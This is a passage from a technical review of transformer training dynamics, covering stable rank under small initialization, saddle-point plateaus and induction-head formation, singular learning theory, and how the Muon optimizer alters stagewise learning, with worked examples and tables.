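Hang and colleagues also compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the correct next token, over 4 billion validation tokens. For most tokens, the probability changed little or fell slightly. The gains were largest on fairly difficult tokens, such as the steps of a short calculation, and smaller on the very hardest, which were often noise or rare symbols. Hang and colleagues suggest that a model whose complexity grows slowly learns simple rules before it memorises. The token analysis is consistent with this explanation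 but does not test it.

### Why γ above 1 hurts

Smaller starting weights may help, but there may be a limit to how small they should be. Hang and colleagues compared the size of a token's starting vector, the embedding, with the size of everything the layers add to it.

The embedding's entries also have standard deviation d^(−γ), so its length is about d^(1/2 − γ). RMSNorm rescales this to √d, whatever the value of γ. A feedforward layer then applies two random matrices, each of which multiplies the length by about d^(1/2 − γ). Its output therefore has length d^(3/2 − 2γ), and the ratio to the embedding is

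d^(3/2 − 2γ) / d^(1/2 − γ) = d^(1 − γ)

For a width of 2,048, the ratio is about 45 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1, and 0.02 at γ = 1.5. Above γ = 1, the network at first passes its input through almost unchanged. In the experiments, the measured ratio followed the formula. The final loss improved as γ increased to 1 and got worse beyond it.

The balance falls at γ = 1 because this recipe shrinks the embeddings along with the other weights, so the value does not apply to transformers in general. If the embedding entries instead kept a standard deviation of 1, the ratio would be d^(1 − 2γ), and the balance would move to γ = 0.5.

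### A fall and a climb in stable rank

Hang and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the query, key, value and feedforward matrices in all 24 layers, but not the attention output matrix. At γ = 1, the stable rank fell steeply at the start and then climbed, while at γ = 0.5 it began high and declined slowly. The similarity between rows of the matrices showed that at γ = 1 the rows soon aligned in a few blocks, the condensation described earlier, and later spread out again. No such phase appeared at γ = 0.5.

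The same learned change can make the measured rank grow gradually after a small initialization and shrink after an ordinary one, because these measurements are of the whole weights, meaning the initial values plus the learned change. The table shows this for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, using standard approximations for a few strong components added to a random matrix.

| Learned change | Its stable rank | Stable rank of the weights, γ = 1 | Stable rank of the weights, γ = 0.5 |
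|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 512 | 512 |
| 1 component of strength 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 185 |
| 3 components of strength 5 | 3 | 3.0 | 79 |
| 10 components of strength 8 | 10 | 10.0 | 41 |

The squared singular values of the initial random weights sum to 1 at γ = 1 (the small initialization) and to 2,048 at γ = 0.5 (the ordinary one). With the small initialization, even one modest learned component outweighs the random part, and from then on the weights are almost identical to the learned change. With the ordinary initialization, the random part still makes up most of the sum, and the stable rank falls because the largest singular value is growing.

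The rise at γ = 1 is therefore fairly good evidence that the stable rank of the learned change grew, even though the measurement includes the starting weights. The decline at γ = 0.5 is weak evidence about whether it grew or shrank.

Even the rise in stable rank does not show separate stages, since stable rank also rises when many weak components grow together. Hang and colleagues did not report individual singular values over time or match the rise to drops in the loss. Their query matrix also combines all heads in a layer, so its stable rank cannot show when any one head's query-key product gained a component.

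The optimizer also makes long plateaus less likely. AdamW moves a weight by up to roughly the learning rate at each step, and the peak rate for the largest model was 0.0002. At that rate, a weight of typical starting size can double in two or three steps when γ = 1, compared with about 110 steps when γ = 0.5. In this setting, a small start may matter mainly because the random part of the weights quickly becomes unimportant, rather than because training stays near a saddle.

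### Query and key spectra that settle early

*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, published in July 2026 by Henry Ndubuaku, Karen Mosoyan and colleagues, tracked different kinds of matrices over much longer training. The researchers wanted to know what transformers lose without feedforward layers. Their models had 6 to 87 million parameters and trained on up to 105 billion tokens, mostly from a synthetic corpus with a lot of worked reasoning. They mainly used the Muon optimizer, which a later section explains, with AdamW as a control.

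Removing the feedforward layers from a 20-layer model raised the loss by 0.47. But the loss of a 20-layer attention-only model was within 0.006 of that of a 4-layer standard model with the same number of parameters, about 24 million. The researchers then looked at the stable rank of the weights, averaged over layers, to see where each architecture stored what it had learned.

In every model, the query and key spectra settled within the first quarter of training and hardly changed afterwards. The output matrix in attention-only models and the second feedforward matrix in standard models, which both write into the token vectors, kept gaining stable rank for as long as the learning rate stayed constant. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that a model learns early where to attend and keeps adding content for much longer.

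The timing was the same under AdamW as under Muon, but the stable-rank levels differed. The query and output spectra of the attention-only models were two to three times flatter under Muon. The stable rank at which a matrix settles therefore reflects the optimizer as much as the task.

Early settling can be consistent with gradual rank growth, because the saved checkpoints are far apart and the first comes a quarter of the way through the run. In the longest runs, that is after about 25,000 steps and 26 billion tokens, which is nearly three quarters of the total number of tokens used in the small-initialization study. The query and key matrices could have gone through many stages before then. In small models, the query and key weights started later but still within hundreds of steps, so weights that start late could also settle before the first checkpoint.

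These models also normalise each head's queries and keys, and training diverged without this step at the tuned learning rate. With normalisation, doubling W_Q does not change the attention scores, so small query and key weights do not produce small scores. This removes the slow escape from zero that the theory predicts for the query-key product.

The continuing rise in the output matrices is closer to gradual rank growth, but their stable rank fell again when the learning rate decayed at the end. Noise from the training batches would produce a similar pattern, since a high learning rate adds noise in many directions and that noise fades as the rate falls. Altaf's count of singular values could show how much of the rise came from learning.

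### Singular values can settle while the weights keep changing

Early settling also occurs outside the query and key matrices. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each matrix's singular values by their sum and tracked this normalised spectrum during training. They used AdamW to train GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 billion and 2 billion, and repeated the smallest GPT-2 run with Muon. In every run, the spectrum approached its final shape much earlier than the weights approached their final values.

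In the smallest GPT-2 model, the spectrum changed rapidly for about 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The spectrum's rate of change then dropped about a hundredfold, just as the loss began a long, slow decline. This happened in both attention and feedforward matrices.

The study measured closeness to the final spectrum by cosine similarity, which can stay high even when stable rank changes a lot. For example, a matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 100, and a matrix with one singular value of 3 and ninety-nine of 1 has a stable rank of 12, yet the cosine similarity of their spectra is 0.98. The stable rank of Ndubuaku and colleagues' output matrices could therefore have kept rising even while their spectra looked close to final by this measure.

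Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also proved, for a one-layer model, that the normalised spectrum must change more slowly as the weights grow, and that its rate of change then limits how fast the loss can fall. The proof assumes that the weights keep growing and that no singular value becomes too small relative to the largest. The link with the loss was less simple in the experiments, where cutting the learning rate lowered both the loss and the spectrum's rate of change, but weight decay lowered the final loss while raising that rate.

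A settled spectrum is also weak evidence about the rank of the learned change, because that rank can grow step by step while the spectrum stays fixed. Suppose the weights start as an identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1, and training rotates it by 90 degrees within one pair of coordinates. The singular values stay at 1, but the learned change now has rank 2. Rotating a second pair raises the rank to 4, again without changing the singular values.

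Something like this happens when a trained language model adapts to new material. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo 2 models on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text. The singular values hardly changed, but their directions did. Restoring an adapted model's original singular values had no effect on its quality. The researchers could also discard up to the smallest half of the learned change's singular values without significant harm. This shows that much of the change was unnecessary, but not that a few directions would have been enough.

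In the larger models that Borodin and colleagues studied, query spectra were still developing after the point at which those of Ndubuaku and colleagues had settled. Borodin and colleagues trained separate 1-billion-parameter models on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens and also examined a released model trained on 4 trillion. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the query heads had a smooth tail of large singular values. From 100 billion tokens on, they had isolated large values and several narrow peaks, and some matrices had a much lower effective rank than the rest. The comparison is rough because each of the three shorter runs had its own complete learning-rate schedule.

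### Training on formal derivations first

Pretraining on text can start from weights already trained on other data. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model with the Qwen3 architecture on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before training it on ordinary text. The model had to produce the next step of a derivation, using 247 patterns of inference. They then replaced its embeddings and output layer and trained it with AdamW on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared it with a model that started from random weights and two first trained on bracket languages or simple algorithms such as sorting.

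During language training, the stable rank of the attention weights dropped sharply and then levelled off in all four models. Models with earlier symbolic training generally started lower. Unlike the curves from the small-initialization runs, these did not climb markedly after the drop. They look more like the curves at γ = 0.5, and the same caution applies.

The stable rank of both attention and feedforward weights kept falling until the end of the logic stage, whereas with brackets or algorithms it fell only in the first steps. The strongest directions evidently kept growing faster than the others. We would not expect this if each new component soon became as strong as the earlier ones, but weaker components could still have appeared.

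The final perplexities were close, at 11.07 after logic and 11.18 from a random start, but average accuracy on 17 small language tasks was 87.4% after logic and 77.3% from a random start. When Cheng and colleagues set 40% of the weights to zero, the logic-trained model lost 14.4% of its accuracy, compared with 24.7% for the model trained from a random start. This pruning removes individual weights, not directions, so it does not test whether a few directions are sufficient. Each full-length result comes from a single run.

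### Activations have a rank of their own

Some studies measure the rank of activations, the vectors that a layer computes when it processes text. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) used the participation ratio of query and key activations. They trained 36 small models with 4, 6 or 8 layers and about 4 to 8 million parameters on individual characters from WikiText-103, using AdamW.

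Averaging over random seeds left 54 trajectories, one for each layer of each configuration. The queries' participation ratio rose in 49 and the keys' fell in 50. The gap between queries and keys widened in all 54. In released language models, however, the gap widened over training in only one of six series of checkpoints. In GPT-2 small, it grew early and then shrank, so the small models behind the 54 trajectories may have shown only an early phase.

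Gupta and colleagues point out that this is not the rank of the weights. Activations also depend on the inputs. If W_Q is a 2 by 2 identity matrix and the inputs vary with variances 1 and 0.01, the queries have a participation ratio of 1.02. If both variances are 1, the ratio is 2 with the same W_Q.

The rank of activations and the rank of attention weights can move in opposite directions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reported three phases in the effective rank of activations in OLMo 2 and Pythia models. Cheng and colleagues found a matching rise and later fall in their own runs. Early in language training, the effective rank of the activations rose while the stable rank of the attention weights fell.

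Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the weights in 8-layer models trained for 15 epochs with five seeds. Every 100 steps, they either restored the key matrix's original singular values or shrank all but the largest 32. In another variant, they froze the whole key matrix at its starting value.

| Key matrix | Validation loss | Effective rank of the attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 1.207 | 9.7 |
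| Original singular values restored | 1.216 | 11.1 |
| Weaker singular values shrunk | 1.227 | 6.0 |
| Frozen | 1.217 | 10.8 |

Freezing the key matrix raised the loss by only about 0.01. The learned change in a frozen key matrix has rank zero, but the query-key product can still change through the queries. So, at least in models this small, a head may still be learning even when the spectrum of its key matrix does not change.

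### Which patterns fit gradual rank growth

The rise in stable rank at γ = 1 agrees best with the theory, because the initial weights were deliberately small and the trained weights nearly equal the learned change. The rising rank of the output matrices reported by Ndubuaku and colleagues also agrees, but less clearly, since noise may contribute and most of the growth in standard transformers was outside attention.

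The query and key spectra settle early, which conflicts with the idea that attention steadily gains rank throughout pretraining. Rank could still grow in the first part of training, and the rank of the learned change could grow later through rotation. The absence of a condensed phase at γ = 0.5 is also evidence against early low rank in the weights themselves, but the theory's claim is about the learned change. The activation studies neither support nor contradict that claim.

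Shivagunde and colleagues computed the singular values of the total weight change, the last checkpoint minus the first, for query, value and feedforward matrices in LLaMA-style models with 60 to 350 million parameters. One of the training methods they included, GaLore, restricts each gradient update to a low-rank subspace, yet its total change had a spectrum close to that of ordinary training. Its many low-rank updates had added up to a change spread across many more directions. This measurement is closer to what is needed to study gradual rank growth, but it cannot show the order in which the directions appeared because it compares only the first and last checkpoints.

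## Whether sudden loss drops are escapes from saddle points

Transformers often stop improving for a while and then improve suddenly, and it is tempting to treat every such plateau as a saddle point. The loss curve alone cannot justify this, because training is also slow on a gentle slope with no saddle nearby. Four further observations would support a saddle:

- The gradient, averaged over a large sample of data, is much smaller on the plateau than during the drop.
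- The loss curves downward in some direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then has a negative eigenvalue.
- Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau, in proportion to log(1/α) for products of two weights.
- A new component, such as a head or a direction in the weights, grows at the drop.

The loss ½(1 − pq)² from the background section has a saddle point at p = q = 0 and illustrates what to expect near one. At p = q = 0.001, the gradient has length 0.0014, compared with a peak of 0.54 on the way to the minimum, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are about 1 and −1.

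Each observation can mislead on its own. Negative curvature also occurs on steep slopes. But a loss that depends on a product of three weights has almost no curvature when the weights are near zero. For the loss ½(1 − pqr)² with all three weights at 0.01, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian is only −0.02.

The diagonal attention head that Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained passes the last two tests. The evidence for ordinary transformers is much less complete.

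### The induction-head drop

The best-known sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends to the token after the earlier B and predicts C. This usually takes two layers. A head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier B.

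*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and that the models suddenly became better at using context over the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The shift did not coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay, so it seems to come from training itself.

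They also altered the architecture so that a single layer could form the circuit. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This is good evidence that the ability depends on a new component. The experiment provides little evidence about saddles, because the overall loss had only a small bump in this window and no long plateau on which to measure the gradient or curvature.

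A smaller version of the task does have a plateau. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a model sees two labelled examples and has to label a new item that matches one of them. Guessing among all five possible labels gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The model first learned a partial solution, choosing at random between the two labels in its context, and the loss plateaued at the value this gives, ln 2, or 0.69. Induction heads then formed, the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

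### Plateaus at n-gram solutions

Markov chains make these partial solutions easier to identify. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gave every training sequence its own randomly chosen chain, usually with two or three states, so the model has to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. A unigram solution counts how often each state has occurred, and a bigram solution counts how often each state has followed the current one.

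For example, suppose a two-state chain stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and in state 2 with probability 0.6, so it spends 80% of its time in state 1. If the sequence is long enough to estimate the probabilities well, the loss is 0.69 for assigning both states equal probability, 0.50 for the unigram solution and 0.39 for the bigram solution.

A two-layer attention-only transformer quickly reached the unigram loss and improved only slightly for a long time before its loss dropped close to the best possible value. During the plateau, its predictions were closest to those of the unigram solution. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. A one-layer transformer never made the second drop. With three heads per layer and chains whose next state depends on the last two states,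 the model progressed from uniform guessing to unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams.

Edelman and colleagues then trained transformers on data whose unigram counts carried no information, such as a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9, whichever state that is, and so spends half its time in each. These transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The unigram solution therefore seems to delay the full one. This is consistent with a saddle at the unigram solution, but also with a gentle slope there.

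A simplified version of the model, with one matrix for the second layer and a list of position weights for the first, could express the unigram solution but spent little or no time at it. So a partial solution does not always produce a plateau. In this simplified model, the first gradient step moves the second layer toward the bigram solution but gives the first layer no useful information about which position to attend to. The first layer singles out the previous token only at the second step.

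Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that the gradient does almost vanish at such partial solutions. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a weight θ is the average over the data of

(p_model − p_true) · ∂ log p_model/∂θ

Suppose that both the model's prediction and its sensitivity to small weight changes depend only on the current token. We can then average p_true over the earlier tokens, which gives the bigram probabilities. If the model predicts exactly these, the difference between its prediction and p_true averages to zero, and so does the gradient. The condition on sensitivity is essential because even if a model's predictions ignore earlier tokens, the gradient need not be zero when a small weight change would make the predictions depend on them.

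Varre and colleagues built weights that meet both conditions in a simplified two-layer transformer. Each first-layer head copies the token a fixed number of positions back, and the second layer attends to past positions with a matching history. Switching off the heads for distant positions turns an n-gram solution into one for a shorter history. For sequence length T and attention scores of size c, the gradient at these points is at most of order

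√c × (squared estimation error) + T√c e^(−c)

The estimation error is the difference between the true probabilities and those counted from the sequence. (The paper has this term shrinking exponentially with T. Squared errors of counted frequencies normally shrink like 1/T, which is still enough for the gradient to vanish if c grows in proportion to T.)

The theorem therefore establishes a small gradient only in the limit of long sequences and large attention scores. It does not cover curvature, and Varre and colleagues leave open whether training escapes through curvature or through random noise in the batches.

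Their experiment is far from this limit. The sequences had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, and the next token depended on the last two. There are 25 possible two-token histories, so a sequence contains each only about once on average. Training a model with two first-layer heads for 16,384 steps with Adam still produced clear plateaus. Both heads first attended evenly, then moved to the previous token, and finally one moved to the token before that. This is the same pattern of shared learning and later separation as in the Markov-chain task with ranked positions.

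Measurements of curvature on a plateau are rare. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at checkpoints along a plateau and the drop after it, in three versions of its task. The smallest eigenvalue was negative on the plateau in all three. In one version, typical values were 2.8 for the largest and −0.005 for the smallest, although the smallest was much closer to zero at some checkpoints. Under gradient flow, a component growing at a rate of 0.005 takes about 920 units of time to grow by a factor of 100, so we would expect a long plateau.

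After training converged, the smallest eigenvalue was slightly positive, at about 0.0001, and the paper concludes that the model had reached a true local minimum. This positive value is weaker evidence than the negative ones because the paper estimates eigenvalues with 50 rounds of power iteration, and an estimate that has not converged lies above the true smallest eigenvalue. A slightly negative eigenvalue could therefore be estimated as positive, but a negative estimate is unlikely to have the wrong sign, apart from noise due to the batch of 512 examples.

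### Matrix completion, and progress hidden by a flat loss

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer BERT model with eight heads per layer to fill in missing entries of 7 by 7 matrices of rank 2. Each step used 256 new matrices with about 30% of their entries hidden. The loss plateaued until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply, with no change in the training settings.

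On the plateau, the model copied the visible entries and predicted zero for the hidden ones. The hidden entries have a mean of zero and a variance of 2/9 (0.222), so zero is the best prediction for a model that cannot combine entries. The model's error on hidden entries was 0.224, and replacing every attention pattern with a uniform average did not change it. At the end of training, the error was 0.013, and the same replacement raised it to 0.218. By then, many heads had learned to attend to entries in the same row or column as the one being predicted.

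To find out which parts of the model were slow to learn, Gopalani and colleagues reset one part at a time to random weights and retrained it with all the others frozen at their final values. The feedforward layers and token embeddings learned without a plateau. The attention layers still had one, and the position embeddings had the longest, with the loss dropping just before step 40,000. Attention can therefore be slow to learn even when the rest of the model is already trained.

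The loss dropped once although the matrices have rank 2, so the number of drops does not match the number of components here. That rank is also a property of the data, not the weights. The study tracked what the model computed but did not measure the gradient or the curvature, so it identifies what changed at the drop but does not establish what caused the plateau.

In a follow-up, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), Gopalani and Hu looked for changes that don't show up in the loss. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They used one layer with a single head of linear attention, so a saturated softmax can't be the cause of the plateau.

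The model soon learned to copy the first number but did poorly on the rest. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly fell, yet the share of attention on the correct positions rose steadily. Strengthening attention at those positions by a factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and weakening it made the plateau longer. When Gopalani and Hu started from the final embeddings, query weights and key weights, the rest of the model learned without a noticeable plateau. Starting from the final feedforward weights did not help.

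These interventions show that attention was the bottleneck. Both a saddle and a gentle slope can produce steady progress under a flat loss. In the loss ½(1 − pq)², for example, both weights can grow to 20% of their final size while the loss falls by only 8%.

Gopalani and Hu also found that the model's internal vectors for different positions became nearly parallel during the plateau (cosine similarity of about 0.95) and that its outputs became repetitive. The same happened early in the training of large language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Nearly parallel vectors resemble the condensation of weights described earlier, but they are not evidence of low-rank weights or a nearby saddle.

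### Slow growth without a saddle

*The emergence of sparse attention* analyses a plateau where the loss slopes gently. The input is a list of T random d-dimensional vectors, and the target is a fixed matrix W* applied to the last vector. The model takes a weighted average of the vectors, with weights given by a softmax over T learned scores, and multiplies it by a matrix W. It has to learn W* and learn to attend only to the last vector.

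Two numbers describe the training. One is w, the amount by which W has grown in the direction of W*, and the other is Δ, the lead of the last vector's score over the others. Both start at exactly zero, and near the start they obey

dw/dt = (1 + Δ)/(T√d)

dΔ/dt = w/(T√d)

With T = 512 and d = 64, T√d is 4,096, so w initially grows at a rate of only 0.00024. Attention cannot start to change until w has grown, just as the query and key weights cannot start to grow until the value-output product has. Then w and attention speed each other up, and the loss drops suddenly.

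The time to remove a fraction ε of the initial loss is about

½ T√d ln(ε T√d)

For ε = 0.8 this gives about 16,600 units of time, or 36,000 if the sequence is twice as long.

This plateau has no saddle point. A linear network started at exactly zero never moves, but this model leaves the plateau in finite time even from zero, because uniform attention gives the relevant vector a weight of 1/T. In the full equations for w and Δ, the gradient is nonzero at all finite values. The plateau would still pass two of the tests for a saddle, since the gradient is small and the Hessian at the start has an eigenvalue of about −0.0002. Shrinking the starting scale α distinguishes the two cases, because the length of this plateau approaches a fixed value, while a plateau caused by a saddle keeps getting longer.

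The result depends on W being a single matrix, but in a real attention head W is a product of value and output weights. If both factors start near zero, the gradient is nearly zero too, and the plateau again depends on log(1/α). Evenly spread attention would still slow the growth by a factor of T. A real plateau can therefore come from both a saddle and evenly spread attention, and the toy model only shows that the saddle is not necessary.

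The data also affect the length of the plateau. If the relevant vector occurs B times in the sequence, the model can use any of the copies, and the plateau is about B times shorter. Repetition across sequences helps as well. Suppose a particular vector x̃ is the relevant one in a fraction p of the sequences. The model learns the right output for x̃ first, which draws attention to the correct position and speeds up everything else. The plateau's length is then proportional to

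T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

For d = 64 and p = 0.5, it is a quarter as long as without repetition. The advantage is temporary, because the model takes longer to learn the less common directions fully.

Two-layer transformers trained with Adam on a similar task also had sudden drops in loss. The length of their plateaus grew as sequence length to the power 0.80 and as dimension to the power 1.29, whereas in the toy model the powers are close to 1 and 0.5. The researchers then trained transformers to recall which value was paired with a given key earlier in the sequence, which requires an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau 4.8 times longer, and doubling the vocabulary made it 1.7 times longer. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to 4 times faster, and repetition across sequences made it up to 2 times faster, though too much of either led to overfitting.

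These fits vary the data but not the size of the starting weights. They are good evidence that sparse targets cause long plateaus, but they do not rule out a contribution from saddles in the full transformers.

### Degeneracy as a rival account

Singular learning theory explains stages by the degeneracy of the weights, meaning how many ways they can change without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this degeneracy. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. For one weight w with loss w², these values form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. A lower λ means a more degenerate and, in this sense, simpler solution.

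The theory comes from Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, a region of weights is favoured if it has a low value of

n × loss + λ log n

A simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10 is preferred to a complex one with a loss of 0.45 and λ = 50 up to about 7,100 examples, after which the complex one is preferred. The change is sudden and involves no path from one solution to the other, so it involves no saddle.

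Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers, one of which was a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages where the curve of λ levelled off, rather than by plateaus and drops in the loss.

| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
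|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and uses position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |

A fifth period showed no clear change. The other model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression from examples in its context. It ignored the context for the first 1,000 steps and learned to use it by step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, it became worse on unusually large inputs, and many of its normalisation weights went to zero.

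The estimated λ fell during this last period, and also while the language model's previous-token heads were developing. Saddle-to-saddle theory does not readily explain this simplification. It usually predicts that each stage makes the solution more complex, although entries can switch off in diagonal networks. The example of the two Bayesian solutions does not explain it either, because λ rises there. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

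The degeneracy account also has difficulties. It describes transitions in Bayesian inference as the number of examples changes, and so far only an analogy links these to the successive updates of a training run. λ is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a saddle is not a minimum, so estimates made during a plateau need care. Hoogland and colleagues kept the estimation close to the current weights and obtained stable values. They did not establish that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in the model, and the paper's current title replaces "Drives" with "and". Barez and colleagues add that researchers have matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and have not yet used λ to predict one.

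The two accounts are partly compatible, because a plateau could be both degenerate and close to a saddle. Near a saddle with few effective units, many weight changes have no effect. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. Varying the starting scale would again separate the accounts, since the Bayesian argument gives no reason for plateaus to lengthen in proportion to log(1/α).

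### Smooth curves made of many steps

Steps in the loss do not prove that training passes saddles, and learning may still happen in stages when the loss curve is smooth. For example, if the two-layer linear network from the background section has modes of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each starting at 10⁻⁶, the logistic formula gives the following times.

| Mode | Reaches half strength at | Wait until the next mode does | Time to rise from 10% to 90% |
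|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 57.6 | 5.2 | 22 |
| 100 | 460.5 | 4.1 | 220 |

The first two modes produce visible steps in the loss. By the tenth mode, about four are rising at once, and by the hundredth, more than fifty are, so the loss falls smoothly. Every mode still follows the same S-shaped curve, and the network still learns them in order, but it no longer pauses near saddles because some mode is always growing at its full speed. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with ordered learning and gradual rank growth, even where training can no longer be described as a series of saddles.

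Barez and colleagues describe a similar explanation for language models, in which a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, but at different times because some are needed more often than others. Recent work supports this explanation by tracking the loss on individual examples, where groups of examples improve suddenly at the same point in training while the average loss shows nothing unusual.

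*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast between synthetic data and text. In the synthetic data, each token depended on combinations of three others. The model had three simplified attention layers, whose attention patterns did not depend on the tokens. Its loss plateaued first at the loss of the best model limited to pairs of tokens, then at that of the best model limited to triples. The layers changed in order from last to first.

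Their equations for a two-layer version suggest a saddle between these stages. The first layer's weights change at a rate proportional to their size, so they grow slowly from a small start. The second layer has no such delay because a skip connection gives it direct access to the tokens.

On WikiText-103, the training curve of a four-layer BERT-style model had no comparable plateaus. Rende and colleagues therefore tested the model on artificial versions of the text that kept only interactions among a limited number of tokens. Up to about epoch 20, the losses on the different versions were close together. After about epoch 60, the loss had stopped improving on versions with only low-order interactions but kept falling on the version with high-order interactions. The model learned interactions in a similar order to that seen on synthetic data, although this was not visible in the training curve.

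In controlled experiments on induction heads, Barez and colleagues report that many heads developed gradually and their contributions were largely additive, yet the combined effect was a sharp transition. A drop in the loss therefore doesn't have to mean that any single head switched on abruptly. Some sudden changes come from the choice of measure. If a model's accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right rises from 11% to 60%. This cannot explain drops in the loss itself, which is a continuous measure.

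Barez and colleagues judge that the link between head specialisation and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers. Testing it would require choosing a group of tokens whose loss has a plateau, since the average loss over all tokens may not. It would also require measuring the gradient and curvature of the group's loss and repeating the run with smaller starting weights.

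## How the choice of optimizer changes the stages

In the theory, learning plateaus because gradients are small near saddles, and the model learns stronger components first because they have larger gradients. Developers train large models with Adam or Muon, which rescale the gradient before each step and so discard much of the information about its size. Theorists have worked out how this changes the stages for a simplified version of Muon, but they know much less about Adam.

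### Muon and spectral gradient descent

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. At every step it adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones (momentum). This gives a matrix G with singular value decomposition USVᵀ, and Muon then changes the weights by

W ← W − η UVᵀ

where η is the learning rate. It keeps the directions in G but sets every non-zero singular value to one. Computing the decomposition at each step would cost too much, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications (Newton–Schulz iteration). Spectral gradient descent leaves out the momentum and uses the exact decomposition, which makes it easier to analyse.

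If the gradient has singular values 3, 1 and 0.001, gradient descent moves the weights 3,000 times as far along the first direction as along the third, while spectral gradient descent moves them equally far along all three. So if the gradient of a 512 by 128 query matrix has full rank, the first spectral step produces a change with a stable rank of 128, the highest possible, even if a single direction dominates the gradient.

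### Two modes that grow together

In the two-layer linear network from the background section, with aligned and balanced starting weights, gradient flow changes p and q at rates q(s − pq) and p(s − pq). These rates are the singular values of the two layers' gradients, so the continuous-time version of spectral gradient descent replaces them with one:

dp/dt = dq/dt = 1 while pq < s

The difference p − q now stays constant, instead of p² − q². From a start near zero, both weights equal t, and the learned strength is

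a(t) = min(t², s)

A mode of strength s is therefore complete at time √s. The table follows the modes of strengths 3 and 1.

| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Loss | Stable rank of W₂W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.06 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.20 |
| 1.73 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |

With this method, the modes grow together, and the weak one finishes first. The loss has no plateau, and reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ delays both modes by only about 0.001 time units. Under gradient flow from α = 0.001, the strong mode grew first after a long plateau, and the weak one followed after another plateau. The time units of the two methods are not comparable, but the shapes of the curves are.

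The path also stays away from the middle saddle, where the network has learned only the strong mode. It gets closest at the final solution, which is 1.41 from the saddle, whereas gradient flow passed within about 0.04. The stable rank falls from 2 to 1.11, while under gradient flow it rose from 1.00 to 1.11. This example therefore has none of the three parts of the stagewise picture.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves the result for any number of modes and credits it to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025). The earlier paper also covers networks with L layers, where a mode finishes at time s^(1/L). The strong mode takes 1.7 times as long as the weak one with two layers and 1.3 times as long with four. Adding layers therefore brings the finishing times closer together, whereas under gradient flow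 it lengthens the plateaus.

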